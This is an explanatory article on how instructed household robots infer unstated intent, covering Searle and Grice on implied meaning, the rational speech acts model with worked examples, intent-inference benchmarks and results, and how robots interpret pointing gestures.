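# How Instructed Robots Infer Unstated Intent and Household Preferences

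## What a household instruction leaves unsaid

Intent inference in household robotics is the problem of working out what a person wants done when their instruction states only part of it. People leave most of it out because other people can fill it in. A robot that tidies or cooks has to fill it in too, using the words of the instruction, what its cameras show and what it has learned about the household. The subject draws on the philosophy of language and psychology as well as engineering, since the question of how listeners infer a speaker's wishes from their words is much older than robots.

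A resident tells a robot to "clean the table", which holds a dirty plate, an empty carton, a half-full mug, a child's drawing and a stack of papers. The instruction does not specify which of these are in the way or where to put them. The plate could go in the sink or the dishwasher, and the papers on a desk, in a drawer or at the far end of the same table. The instruction also does not specify what to throw away. The carton is almost certainly rubbish, unless the family saves cartons for school projects, and the mug may hold cold dregs or a drink that someone poured two minutes ago. Nor does it identify the things that must be kept, such as the drawing and perhaps one signed form halfway down the stack. Finally, it leaves open whether the robot should stop once the surface is clear, once it is dry, or once the plate is back in its cupboard.

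A housemate would fill such gaps without noticing. Listeners do this by pragmatic inference, working out what a speaker means from the words, the context and what the speaker could have said instead. The philosopher Paul Grice analysed this skill, and the rational speech acts (RSA) model later described it with probabilities.

### Words, goals, preferences and norms

The literal interpretation of an instruction is what its words ask for without context. Here that is roughly "make the surface of the table free of dirt", and a robot that wiped carefully around the five objects without lifting them could fairly be said to have done it. The intended goal is the state of affairs the speaker wants the instruction to bring about. Suppose the resident wants the family to be able to sit down to dinner in half an hour. That goal explains why the plate has to be cleared, even though it isn't part of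 the table, and it gives the robot a reason to move the papers but not to bin them.

A preference is how a particular person likes things done, where other ways would also be acceptable. This resident likes the papers stacked neatly on the sideboard, while the neighbours keep theirs in a tray in the study. A robot cannot tell which habit applies by looking at the table. A norm is a rule about what people may, must or must not do, which others are entitled to enforce. For example, the drawing belongs to the child, so nobody else may throw it away without asking her.

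Engineers have a practical reason to keep preferences and norms apart. The resident can drop a preference on the spot ("just put them on a chair tonight") but cannot so easily decide what happens to the drawing, because the child has a claim to it no matter who gives the orders. A robot that stores both facts as things the user likes will let the next speaker override either one. "No mugs in the study" may be one person's taste in one family and a house rule in another, depending on whether the others are entitled to complain when someone breaks it.

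### Searle's Background

Better instructions may not be enough to convey everything the speaker intends. The American philosopher John Searle (1980) argued in *The background of meaning* that, in general, the meaning of a sentence applies to the world only against a background of assumptions and practices that are not themselves part of the meaning.

His example is the verb "cut". It is not ambiguous in the way that "bank" is, yet "Bill cut the grass" and "Sally cut the cake" describe very different acts. Someone told to cut the grass who stabs it with a knife has not obeyed, and neither has someone told to cut the cake who runs a lawnmower over it. Everyone involved can rule out these actions because they know that people want grass short and cake in pieces they can hand round. "Clean" works the same way. Cleaning a window means taking the dirt off it, cleaning a fish means taking out its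 insides, and cleaning a table usually consists largely of carrying things away.

Another of Searle's examples resembles the instructions a household robot receives. A diner orders a steak with fried potatoes. If the restaurant delivers the steak to the diner's house encased in concrete, it has not filled the order, even though the diner spoke literally and never mentioned concrete.

In his 1978 essay "Literal Meaning", Searle argued that even a careful speaker could not write all the assumptions into the sentence. In a passage that the philosopher Christian Beyer quotes in *A contextualist challenge*, he says that the assumptions "are not all and could not all be realized in the semantic structure". They have no definite number, and any sentence that spells one out relies on others. For example, a robot told to "Clean the table and throw out the rubbish" must know what counts as rubbish.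 The resident could say "Throw out anything nobody needs" instead, but then the robot must know whether the child still needs the drawing. Each added clause helps but leaves something smaller unstated.

Emma Borg disputes the argument. As Beyer reports in *Two kinds of knowledge about truth conditions*, she holds that a competent speaker who understands the parts of the strange sentence "John cut the sun" understands the whole, even though nobody has a practice of cutting suns. Beyer agrees with her on this point and says that people lack the know-how to check whether such a sentence is true. The disagreement changes little for a robot. Even if "clean the table" has a complete meaning of its own, the robot still needs the know-how to recognise when it has made the table clean.

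Searle's argument also implies that even a robot that follows instructions literally makes assumptions. Sanding the table down to bare wood would remove the dirt, so a robot that reaches for a cloth instead already relies on an assumption about what cleaning is for. That assumption comes from its programmers or its training data.

### Where the interpreting happens

Builders of household robots in 2026 commonly follow one of two designs. In the first, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text, serves as the planner. Given a camera picture and the instruction "clean the table", it produces a step such as "pick up the carton". The step calls a motor skill, a separate controller for grasping, carrying or wiping. After the skill has run, the planner receives a new picture and produces the next step. Because the planner interprets the instruction and can write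 out its steps, an engineer can have the software display "put the drawing in the bin" before the arm moves, and block it. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) expected general-purpose models to take on more of this work, including deciding where objects belong. They mention that Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, had already connected its machines to OpenAI's models for this purpose.

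The second design is the vision-language-action model (VLA). Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, defines a VLA as a single network that turns camera images and a worded instruction into motor commands, whereas older robots chained together separate modules for vision, planning and movement. What a VLA does with a half-full mug depends on its training data. If the people who recorded the demonstrations always carried mugs to the sink, the robot will tend to carry this one there too, even with coffee still in it. Their habits shape how the robot interprets the instruction, and because a VLA need not write out its steps, an engineer may have no text to check.

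Many systems fall somewhere in between. Figure's *Helix* has a slow part that handles high-level goals and a fast part that turns the slow part's output into movement 200 times a second. The slow part interprets the instruction, but its output is a "latent" representation, an array of numbers that nobody can read as a sentence. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) presents a VLA for homes and explains that such a robot must generalise at several levels at once because every home has different objects in different places. Its training therefore mixes recordings of movement with examples in which the model has to predict the next high-level step.

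Limited memory is a problem for both designs. Much of the evidence about the drawing is outside the camera's view, such as the family's other drawings pinned to the fridge door, or the tears last week when one went missing. Alper Canberk of Sunday Robotics says in a report by WFTV, a Florida television station, that current robot models can be strong over short periods but often work with limited effective memory. In his view, even taking a plate from the table to the dishwasher requires a durable representation of the home.

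Some companies have people help their robots. 1X, which is taking orders for a home robot called NEO, will let owners schedule remote supervision by an expert for unfamiliar or complicated tasks, according to Market Business News. A person may be interpreting the instructions during those sessions, so the state of the table afterwards may not show how well the robot understood them.

### Two opposite failures

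Excessive literalism is doing what the words say when context shows that the speaker meant something else. For example, the robot wipes around the plate, carton and mug and reports that it has finished, even though dinner is half an hour away. Overconfident guessing is acting on an inferred wish without enough evidence for it. For example, the robot decides that the resident wants a bare table, pours the coffee down the sink and puts the drawing and papers out with the recycling.

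Both definitions depend on the evidence the robot had when it acted, whatever the result. A robot that threw the papers away without reading them was guessing, even if they turn out to be junk mail. If nothing in the room suggested another interpretation, a robot that does exactly as told is not being too literal.

Guessing wrong is the worse mistake here, because the resident can repeat a request but may never get the drawing back. Taking instructions literally is not always safer, though. If the resident had said "throw away everything on the table", meaning the remains of lunch, a literal robot would have destroyed the drawing, while a robot more willing to guess might have saved it.

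The fixes for these failures also work against each other. If designers make a robot readier to infer unstated wishes so that it stops wiping around plates, it will also infer more wrong ones. If they then restrain it because it has thrown out a letter, it will leave more cartons standing. A robot that never discards anything will never throw out a child's drawing, but it is not much use for clearing up. Better information eases the trade-off, because a robot that can tell rubbish from things that matter can discard cartons readily and still be careful with papers. Making that distinction has become a research problem of its own.

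### How well home robots perform

Home robots still fail often and for many reasons, so their overall results reveal little about how well they understand people. The most detailed recent numbers from real homes come from the robot maker Figure. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced on 17 September 2026 that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robot was doing tasks there without any new training. The robot, running a model called Helix 2.5, had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure gave no partial credit and counted any safety intervention by a person as a failure. According to Levi's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Figure reported success in 237 of 420 attempts (56%),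 against 8.3% for a version without pretraining on the company's videos of human behaviour. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* cautions that independent reviewers have yet to examine the results, and Figure says that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

Those trials barely tested whether the robot could interpret an instruction. The homes and objects were new to it, but Figure had trained it elsewhere for all three tasks and fixed the scoring rules in advance. Tidying the living room meant putting 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, at no more than a minute per toy, so the robot did not have to work out what a resident meant by "tidy".

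The 12% success rate that Stanford HAI reports for robots on "real household tasks" comes from a simulation. BEHAVIOR-1K is a set of 1,000 simulated activities based on surveys of what people would like robots to do for them. In a 2025 contest on this benchmark, the best team fully completed 12.4% of the tasks and scored about 26% with partial credit. Here too, the scoring rules state the goal beforehand. Rivière and Denain, whose review predates Helix 2.5, rated tidying a bedroom and folding basic laundry as "validated in lab", the highest rating they gave any of their six household tasks. Their version of tidying lets people tell the robot where each category of item belongs, so the robot has few preferences left to infer.

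Paying customers don't write scoring rules for the robots that clean their homes. X Square Robot, a company in Shenzhen, sends its robots out with human cleaners, and People's Daily's *AI-powered cleaning robots team up with humans for home services* describes one clearing rubbish and sorting the things on tables while the cleaner does the bedrooms. The company's chief executive, Wang Qian, admits that the robot sometimes puts slippers in the kitchen or stops halfway through wiping a table to "think", and that an employee steps in remotely when it fails, according to a Reuters report retold by the Czech news site iDNES.cz. The robot may misplace the slippers because it misreads what the household wants, but it may also mistake them for something else or lose track of which room it is in. Wang's remark doesn't show which of these is the cause.

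A robot's success rate does not separate misinterpretation from motor failure. If a job succeeds only when the robot both understands the instruction and carries it out, then *s* = *i* × *m*, where *s* is the success rate, *i* is the share of instructions the robot interprets correctly, and *m* is the share of those that it completes. Since *m* cannot exceed 1, a success rate of 56% on open-ended requests would show only that *i* is at least 56%. A success rate of 12% would leave *i* anywhere from 12% to 100%. The robot may understand every request but fail to carry out most of them, or it may misinterpret most requests and complete all the others.

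## Working out what the words imply

A resident who tells her partner "we're out of milk" as he leaves to go shopping is asking him to buy some, although she says only that there is none left. Philosophers have explained how listeners infer such requests from their assumptions about speakers. Robot builders expressed this explanation first as lists of rules and later as a calculation.

### Grice's maxims

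In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), Grice proposed that people in a conversation normally follow a cooperative principle, each saying what their shared purpose calls for at that point. He divided the principle into four maxims.

The maxim of Quantity is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. If a table holds blue and white mugs and a resident says "put the blue mugs in the dishwasher", the listener will leave the white ones, because someone who wanted them all moved would have said "the mugs". The maxim of Quality is to say only what one believes and has evidence for. A resident who says "the plates in the dishwasher are clean" has presumably checked, so a robot can put them away without inspecting each one. If someone says "what a lovely clean table" about one covered in crumbs, the remark is obviously false, so the listener concludes that the speaker means something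 else, probably a complaint. The maxim of Relation is to be relevant, so "My mother arrives at six", said straight after "clean the table", sets a deadline. The maxim of Manner is to be clear, brief and orderly, so someone told to "wipe the table and lay out the plates" will wipe first.

The speakers in these examples implied, without saying, that the white mugs should stay and that the table must be clean by six. Grice called this kind of meaning implicature, and a speaker can cancel it without contradiction. The resident can add "and the white ones too, if there's room", but she can't consistently add "but leave the blue ones on the table", because she asked for those to be moved. A robot therefore has a reason to record which parts of its interpretation came from the words and which parts it added. When the resident corrects it about the white mugs, it should drop what it added and keep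 the rest.

Engineers can also use Grice's maxims to sort unclear instructions. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, match each kind to the maxim it breaks. Incomplete instructions break Quantity, ambiguous ones break Manner, those containing false information break Quality, and those unconnected to the task break Relation. Their test uses only incomplete and ambiguous instructions, because they argue that people working together seldom deceive each other or change the subject.

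### Indirect requests

"Can you reach the salt?" is literally a question about the listener's ability, but at dinner almost everyone hears it as a request. Searle called this an indirect speech act, in which a speaker performs one act (requesting) by performing another (asking). Grice's maxims explain how the listener infers the request. The speaker can see that the salt is within reach, so she doesn't need an answer, and the listener looks for another purpose that would make the question relevant. The request is an implicature, so the speaker can cancel it. A physiotherapist might say, "Can you reach the salt? Don't pass it, I want to see how your shoulder is doing."

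People also make indirect requests of robots, at least where good manners call for it. In *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!*, Williams, Thames and colleagues (2018) had 49 people give orders to a small wheeled robot steered by an operator in a nearby room. For some participants the robot was a waiter in a mock restaurant, and for others it knocked down towers of cans. For half of the participants, the robot took every indirect request literally. When asked "Could you bring me a salad?", it said that it could and asked for a command. It answered "I need a salad" with the reply in the paper's title. Of the 295 utterances that concerned the task, 52% were indirect. Indirect requests made up about 75% of what people said in the restaurant and 16% with the towers. Many people kept making indirect requests to the robot that never understood them, though less often, and some settled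 on whatever phrasing had worked. The literal robot also did worse at the task, and people thought less of it. Household chores probably fall somewhere between the two settings, since families have habits of politeness but no script as fixed as a restaurant's.

Zhang, Ratnayake and colleagues (2025), in *Can you pass that tool?*, ran a similar comparison on physical work. Thirty-six people did three tasks at a table with a humanoid-looking robot, which understood indirect requests for half of them. That half gave higher ratings for the teamwork, their trust in the robot and its human-likeness, though these ratings measure only how well people felt the work went. In interviews, participants said that indirect requests suited some tasks better than others. Hidden operators again interpreted the requests, so both experiments are evidence that this understanding is worth having, but they don't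 show that a machine can provide it.

Early programs that interpreted utterances themselves used handwritten rules. *Going Beyond Literal Command-Based Instructions*, by Williams, Briggs and colleagues, described one such program in 2015. Each rule links a type of utterance, in a given context, to an intention, and carries two numbers between 0 and 1. The lower number is how much the evidence supports the conclusion, the upper is how far the evidence leaves it possible, and the gap between them represents ignorance. In one example, a man called Jim tells the robot "Commander Z needs a medical kit." If the robot believes that Jim regards it as his subordinate, the rules give the intention "bring the kit" an interval of 0.88 to 0.95. If it believes that Jim regards himself as the subordinate, the rules favour the reading that Jim wants to know where the kits are. If it can't tell, "bring the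 kit" gets 0.47 to 0.67 and "say where it is" gets 0.33 to 0.54, and the robot asks Jim which he means. At home, "Grandma needs her glasses" could likewise be a request to bring the glasses or to say where they are. The paper presents its run on a real robot as a demonstration, not an evaluation.

They chose the numbers in those rules themselves. Wen, Siddiqui and Williams (2020), in *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms*, instead derived them from people's judgments. They asked 37 people what a speaker might mean by sentences such as "Can you get some noodles?", varying whether the listener was a waiter and whether the scene was a restaurant or a friend's house. When the listener was a waiter, 84% of the answers included "wants the hearer to get them some noodles", 62% included "wants to order noodles", and 27% included a plain question about permission.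 The learned interval for the most popular reading was still wide, 0.57 to 0.84. The number of rules depends heavily on how sure the robot's designer wants to be. Wen and colleagues had 115 rules when they kept every rule whose interval centred above 0.5, and six when they raised the threshold to 0.81.

A robot's reply to an indirect request should sometimes address the literal question too. In *Strategies and Mechanisms to Enable Dialogue Agents to Respond Appropriately*, Briggs and Scheutz turned three of Grice's maxims into goals for the robot's own speech (be correct, be informative, be brief) and added politeness. When asked "Can you stop?", their robot says yes and stops. Answering both meanings is polite, and it helps a speaker who was unsure whether the robot could do what was asked. But if the robot is busy, "Yes. Sorry, I am busy" sounds like an acceptance followed by a refusal,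 so the program inserts a "but" to mark the contrast. The literal question in "Would you mind getting off my foot?" isn't worth answering, so a special rule skips it.

Rules of this kind work for phrases with a conventional hidden meaning, such as "can you" and "I need". But many implicatures depend instead on what is in the room and what else the speaker could have said.

### The rational speech acts model

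Suppose a book and the only coat lie on the sofa, and a second book lies on the floor. The resident asks for "the one on the sofa". Her words fit the sofa book and the coat equally well, yet most listeners would lean towards the book. If she had wanted the coat, she could have said "the coat", which fits only one thing, whereas "the book" would have been no clearer than what she said, because there are two. HandMeThat, a benchmark of ambiguous household requests, includes the same puzzle at its third level of difficulty.

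The rational speech acts (RSA) model, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, calculates how strongly a listener should favor an implied meaning. It starts from an imaginary listener who takes words literally, adds a speaker who chooses words with that listener in mind, and ends with a listener who reasons about that speaker.

The literal listener, *L*₀, hears a phrase *u* and rules out every object *o* that it doesn't fit. The remaining objects keep their prior probabilities *P*(*o*), meaning how likely the speaker was to want each one before she spoke, rescaled to add up to 1:

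*L*₀(*o* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*o*) if *u* is true of *o*, and 0 otherwise.

The speaker, *S*₁, wants a particular object and prefers phrases that would lead the literal listener to it, less whatever effort the phrase costs her:

*S*₁(*u* | *o*) ∝ exp(α(log *L*₀(*o* | *u*) − cost(*u*))).

The logarithm is 0 when the phrase would make the literal listener certain of the right object. It falls without limit as the listener's chance of choosing that object approaches zero, so this speaker never uses a false phrase. The number α sets how consistently she picks the best phrase available. When α is high she nearly always picks it, and when α is near 0 she picks almost at random among the true phrases.

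The pragmatic listener, *L*₁, then asks how likely that speaker would have been to use these words for each object, and weighs the answer by the prior:

*L*₁(*o* | *u*) ∝ *S*₁(*u* | *o*) × *P*(*o*).

In the sofa example, suppose the three objects are equally likely beforehand and the available phrases are "the one on the sofa", "the book" and "the coat", all with zero cost. *S*₁ is then proportional to *L*₀ raised to the power α. Given "the one on the sofa", the literal listener assigns probability 1/2 to the sofa book and 1/2 to the coat. Given "the book", it assigns 1/2 to each book, and given "the coat", it assigns probability 1 to the coat.

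A speaker who wants the sofa book has two equally good phrases, so she uses each half the time whatever α is. A speaker who wants the coat chooses between a phrase with weight 1 and one with weight (1/2)^α. At α = 1 she says "the one on the sofa" with probability 0.5/(1 + 0.5), or 1/3, and at α = 4 with probability 1/17. The table also includes a speaker who picks any true phrase at random.

| Object she wants | Chance she says "the one on the sofa" (α = 1) | Same, α = 4 | Same, picking at random |
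|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa book | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Coat | 1/3 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| Floor book | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because the priors are equal, the pragmatic listener only compares the numbers in one column. At α = 1, the probability that she means the sofa book is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.60. At α = 4, it is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/17) = 0.895.

Suppose there is an even chance that the resident chooses her words as the α = 4 speaker does and an even chance that she picks a true phrase at random. If she wants the coat, she says "the one on the sofa" with a probability halfway between 1/17 and 1/2, about 0.28. The listener's confidence that she wants the sofa book drops to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.28), about 0.64.

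The room, the words and the priors stay the same, so 0.60, 0.895 and 0.64 differ only because of what the designer assumed about the speaker. The robot cannot tell from the resident's sentence which figure to trust. If she chooses her words carelessly, a robot that acts on 0.895 is overconfident even though its arithmetic is correct.

Context enters through the prior. If the resident is standing at the door on a cold morning, the robot might reasonably think her four times as likely to want the coat as the sofa book. At α = 4 the words favour the book by 8.5 to 1, so the book is still more likely, with a probability of 0.68. At α = 1 they favour it by only 1.5 to 1, and its probability is 0.27. The robot's choice of object can therefore depend on α, its setting for how carefully people talk, even when the sentence and the room are the same.

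The same arithmetic lets a robot learn about the speaker. Suppose it brings the book and she wanted the coat. A careful speaker would rarely have described the coat that way, and a random one would have done so half the time, so the probability that she picks her words at random rises from 0.5 to about 0.89. After this one failure, the robot should be only about 0.52 confident in its inference the next time she uses a phrase like this. That is close to chance, so it has good reason to ask.

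### When the speaker is not as careful as assumed

A designer who doesn't know how residents choose their words has to pick a default assumption, and one wrong choice is worse than the other. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan studied robots that learn what a person wants by watching what the person does. A "pedagogic" human picks actions to inform the robot, much as the RSA speaker picks words, while a "literal" human acts without considering how the robot will interpret the action. Milli and Dragan proved that assuming a literal human is the more robust choice in any game where human and robot share the same payoff.

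The proof ranks the four pairings of robot and human by payoff. The literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal human, so a robot that expects teaching can do no better with that human and may do worse. The pedagogic human adapts to the literal robot, so the literal robot does at least as well with her as with the literal human. The robot that expects teaching is the best partner for the pedagogic human. That robot therefore has the lowest payoff with a human who isn't teaching and the highest with one who is, while the literal robot falls in between with either human. Experiments with human data supported this ranking and showed that performance was sensitive to the assumption that the human is teaching.

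Milli and Dragan use "literal" in a narrower sense than the one in "excessive literalism." Their literal robot still infers what a person wants from what she did, but reads no meaning into the options she passed over. In the sofa example, it would treat the book and the coat as equally likely and have good reason to ask. The theorem ranks only the worst cases, so it does not show that literal interpretation does better on average. If most residents speak carefully, a robot that assumes so will usually do better than a literal one.

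Ideally the robot would work out which kind of speaker it has. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models do this, using a benchmark called Build What I Mean. The model builds structures from coloured blocks by giving coordinates in text, following instructions from two speakers who sometimes leave out the colour or number of blocks. With Pragmatic Pia, the missing detail always matches the structure built just before. With Literal Lisa, it matches in only 4 of 12 such instructions, though what she does say is always true. After each attempt the model learns what the speaker wanted, so it can discover that its guesses about what Lisa leaves out are often wrong, but that it can rely on what she says.

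In one version of the experiment, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. All three gave lower ratings to Lisa's incomplete instructions than to Pia's and stayed confident about instructions that left nothing out, so they had correctly identified which instructions were the problem. The drop was 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude still drew the usual inference from 92.4% of Lisa's incomplete instructions, as often as with Pia, while GPT-5.1's rate fell from 98% with Pia to 79% with Lisa. Two other models were excluded after a pilot because they gave everything the top rating.

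In the other version, the models could ask one question per instruction. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. Asking therefore scores 5 points if the model uses the answer properly, and guessing scores higher on average only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. By that standard, the robot in the sofa example should act at 0.895 and ask at 0.64. On the twelve incomplete instructions, always asking earns 60 points with either Pia or Lisa, while drawing the usual inference every time earns 120 with Pia and loses 40 with Lisa. The best policy is to trust Pia and question Lisa, but none of the models found it.

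| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1 had lowered its ratings for Lisa the most but never asked her anything. It scored below the 80% (32 of 40 structures) that a builder would get by following every instruction, drawing the usual inference each time and never asking. Gemini asked about practically every omission, including Pia's, where the answer was never in doubt. Human participants in the original study asked more often with Lisa (37.1% of trials) than with Pia (27.5%). The comparison with the models is loose because those figures cover only the half of the participants who asked anything, and their questions carried no penalty and got no reply.

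When Bila and colleagues asked the models to compare the speakers, the models correctly identified Pia as easier to follow but wrongly answered that Lisa left out more information. Both left out the same amount, but only Pia's omissions could be filled in from context. A household robot that makes this mistake about a careless resident will misidentify why the resident's instructions are unclear.

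The benchmark tests one narrow kind of inference in very regular sentences, and asking a question at home doesn't carry a fixed penalty. All three models came out in 2025 and have newer successors. Still, a model can report doubt and fail to act on it, so a robot builder should check both the confidence a robot reports and what it does when it is unsure.

Saad and colleagues' Instruction Inference task tests a listener whose partner is always cooperative. A simulated person in a grid of rooms wants a gem behind locked doors. She walks towards it, then gives the listener an instruction such as "Give me a red key for this door?", when two red doors stand in her way and she needs both red keys. The listener has to work out which gem she is after and fetch whatever she needs to get it. There are 20 scenarios, eight with clear instructions and twelve with incomplete or ambiguous ones. Fifty-two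 students attempted ten each and identified the right goal 80.4% of the time. The hardest scenario, which 56% got right, used the instruction "Can you go get the red key?" in a grid where one red key was free and another was locked away.

The researchers' listener, Tomcat, is a program that passes the scene to a language model. With roughly the same information as the students, GPT-4o identified the goal in 50% of scenarios, DeepSeek-R1 in 60% and Gemma-3-27B in 5%. With seven worked examples and some extra rules in the prompt, the figures rose to 85%, 80% and 30%. Each scenario counts for five percentage points, so GPT-4o's lead over the students is less than one scenario. The extra rules also told the model to infer which gem the person wanted even when her instruction was unclear. The prompt gave the model the assumption that the speaker is cooperative, which is always right in this grid.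 The gain therefore shows that models can draw such inferences when told they are warranted, but not that they can recognize cases like Lisa's, where the inferences are unwarranted.

### Alternatives and cost

The sofa calculation worked because the list of phrases was short, and the result changes considerably when the list does. If the list also includes "the book on the sofa", which fits only one thing, a careful speaker who wants that book will nearly always use that phrase. At α = 4 and with no cost, the probability that "the one on the sofa" means the book then falls from 0.895 to 0.49. Adding "the coat on the sofa" as well raises it to 0.65. Residents could also say "that one" and point, or say "the thing I was reading". Nobody can list everything a person might have said, and leaving a phrase out amounts to assuming that she would never have used it.

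Instructions like "clean the table" are even harder, because the list of possible meanings is also open-ended. Williams and colleagues gave a related reason for choosing rules over Bayesian probabilities in their medical-kit system. They would have needed a table of prior probabilities for every combination of intention and context.

A program can learn how people phrase instructions from data instead of relying on a designer's list of alternative phrasings. *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (Fried, Andreas and Klein, 2017) does this for directions through virtual hallways and for instructions about rearranging objects. It trains one network to turn instructions into actions and another to describe actions in words, both on examples written by people. To follow an instruction, the first network proposes up to 40 action sequences, and the second estimates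 how likely a person would have been to describe each one in exactly those words. The program then picks the sequence with the best combined score. When told to walk along the blue carpet and pass two objects, the first network alone walked too far. The combined system stopped earlier, because a person describing the longer route would probably have said "go to the sofa". The designer needn't list alternatives because the second network spreads its probability over all the sentences it could produce.

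The method raised accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points on directions several sentences long and by 3 to 5 points on single sentences. It raised accuracy by 2.3 and 1.8 points on two sets of object instructions and made no difference on a third. To check that the improvement didn't come merely from using more networks, Fried and colleagues compared ten listeners and ten speakers with twenty listeners. The mixed group was more accurate on all four tasks they tested, although by only half a point on one. The method can't choose an action sequence that the first network failed to propose, and it needs many examples of people describing the results they want. Household robots would need such examples for tidying, ideally from the people who live in the home.

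The cost term is as hard to set as the list of phrases. With all five sofa phrases available and α still at 4, the probability of the book is 0.65 if the designer ignores cost. A penalty of 0.1 per word raises it to 0.78, and a penalty of 0.5 raises it to 0.94, because a person who wants the coat has a short phrase that works and a person who wants the book on the sofa does not.

Length alone is a poor guide to which phrasing people will choose, though. "Could you possibly pass me the salt?" is longer than "pass the salt" and no more informative, so a speaker who cared only about length would hardly ever say it. The restaurant customers in the 2018 study still mostly chose the indirect form, presumably to avoid seeming rude. How much politeness matters depends on who is talking to whom. A guest will use more words to be polite than a teenager asking a sibling, so a robot that serves both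 needs to weigh length against politeness differently for each.

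## Finding the object meant from words, pointing and gaze

People need fewer words when they can point. If a resident says "that one" while pointing towards a shelf, anyone else in the room can tell what she means, but her words alone do little to identify the object. The listener has to work out from the conversation what kind of thing "one" refers to, and "that" suggests at most that the thing is some distance away. If the shelf holds four mugs, the phrase fits all of them equally well, and the probabilities assigned by the literal listener in the RSA model would not change.

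The object a person means is called the referent, and identifying it from words together with pointing, gaze or posture is called embodied reference. The person's words narrow down the kind of object, while their arm and eyes help show where it is. The location is often harder for a robot to work out, because an outstretched arm does not define a single direction.

### Which line a pointing arm follows

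To follow a pointing gesture, software first finds points on the body in the camera image, such as the eye, shoulder, elbow, wrist and fingertip. It then draws a line through two of them and extends it into the room. The line can run from the elbow through the wrist or from the eye through the fingertip. The Touch-Line Transformer, a 2023 model, introduced the eye-to-fingertip line as the "virtual touch line".

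The line along a pointing arm differs from the line from eye to fingertip because people aim with their eyes. Eyiokur, Yaman and colleagues (2025) explain in *CAPE* that people usually line up the pointing finger with the object as they see it. Because the eye is higher than the shoulder, the arm points above the object.

Suppose a resident's eyes are 1.60 m above the floor, her shoulder is 1.40 m above it, and her straight arm puts her fingertip 0.65 m in front of her. She points at a mug 2 m away on a table 0.75 m high. To line up her fingertip with the mug by eye, she holds it 1.32 m above the floor. The line from her eye through her fingertip slopes down at 23 degrees and meets the mug. Her arm slopes down at less than 7 degrees, so a line along it passes about 42 cm above the mug.

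For a straight arm, the gap between the two lines is *h*(*D*/*r* − 1), where *h* is the height of the eye above the shoulder, *D* the distance to the object and *r* the reach of the arm. For the same resident, the gap is 11 cm at 1 m and about 1 m at 4 m. The choice of line therefore matters a great deal for a mug across the kitchen but little for one within arm's reach.

The eye-to-fingertip line can also fail. Eyiokur and colleagues point out that a person may look at the robot while pointing at the mug, and that the camera may not see the head clearly. In those cases the line from wrist to fingertip can be the better guide.

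*LEGS-POMDP* (He, Tellex and Liu, 2026) measured how far several lines deviated from the object in pictures of people pointing. The elbow-to-wrist line was off by 20.2 degrees on average and the eye-to-wrist line by 24.4. The paper ended every line at the wrist because software loses track of fingers more easily, so these figures don't test the eye-to-fingertip line. In the example above, a line from the eye through the wrist would hit the table 43 cm short of the mug.

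They did better by averaging the eye, shoulder and elbow lines and treating the result as a cone whose width depends on how much the three lines differ. The cone's central line was still off by 14.4 degrees, or about half a metre at a distance of 2 m, which is enough to mistake one mug for another on the same table.

### From YouRefIt to 3D scenes

Yixin Chen and colleagues set the standard test for this problem in 2021 with YouRefIt, a collection of about 4,200 recorded cases in which a person indoors points at an object and describes it. A program receives the picture and the sentence and has to draw a box around the object meant. Researchers score the box by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and correct boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A loose box can still count as correct at a threshold of 0.25, so results at that threshold mostly reflect whether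 the program found the right object. Results at 0.75 also depend heavily on how tightly the program drew the box.

The table gives mean average precision on YouRefIt at the 0.25 threshold, a score out of 100 that rises as more boxes are right. Small objects are those that fill less than 0.48% of the picture. The scores come from Eyiokur and colleagues' published comparisons with their own models.

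| Model | All objects | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (words only, no training on YouRefIt) | 57.9 | 38.0 | 74.9 |
| Original YouRefIt model (2021) | 54.7 | 38.5 | 61.6 |
| Touch-Line Transformer, elbow to wrist (2023) | 69.5 | 56.6 | 80.0 |
| Touch-Line Transformer, eye to fingertip (2023) | 71.1 | 55.9 | 81.7 |
| CAPE (2025) | 75.0 | 63.2 | 81.8 |
| Depth-aware method (2025) | 78.7 | 65.7 | 88.4 |

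Grounding DINO, a general object detector that finds whatever a text describes, scored higher than the 2021 model without using the gesture. The words alone must therefore be enough to identify the object in many of the pictures, so a good overall score is weak evidence that a program can interpret pointing. Replacing the forearm line with the eye line raised the score by only 1.6 points, and lowered it by 0.7 on small objects.

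For CAPE, Eyiokur and colleagues trained two copies of a network, one with a narrow band drawn from the head through the fingertip and the other with a band from the wrist through the fingertip. A single network given both bands scored lower (70.2) than one given only the head band (71.9), apparently because the bands conflicted. So they kept the networks separate and chose between their answers largely with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. A narrow band also worked better than a cone, which takes in too many neighbouring objects.

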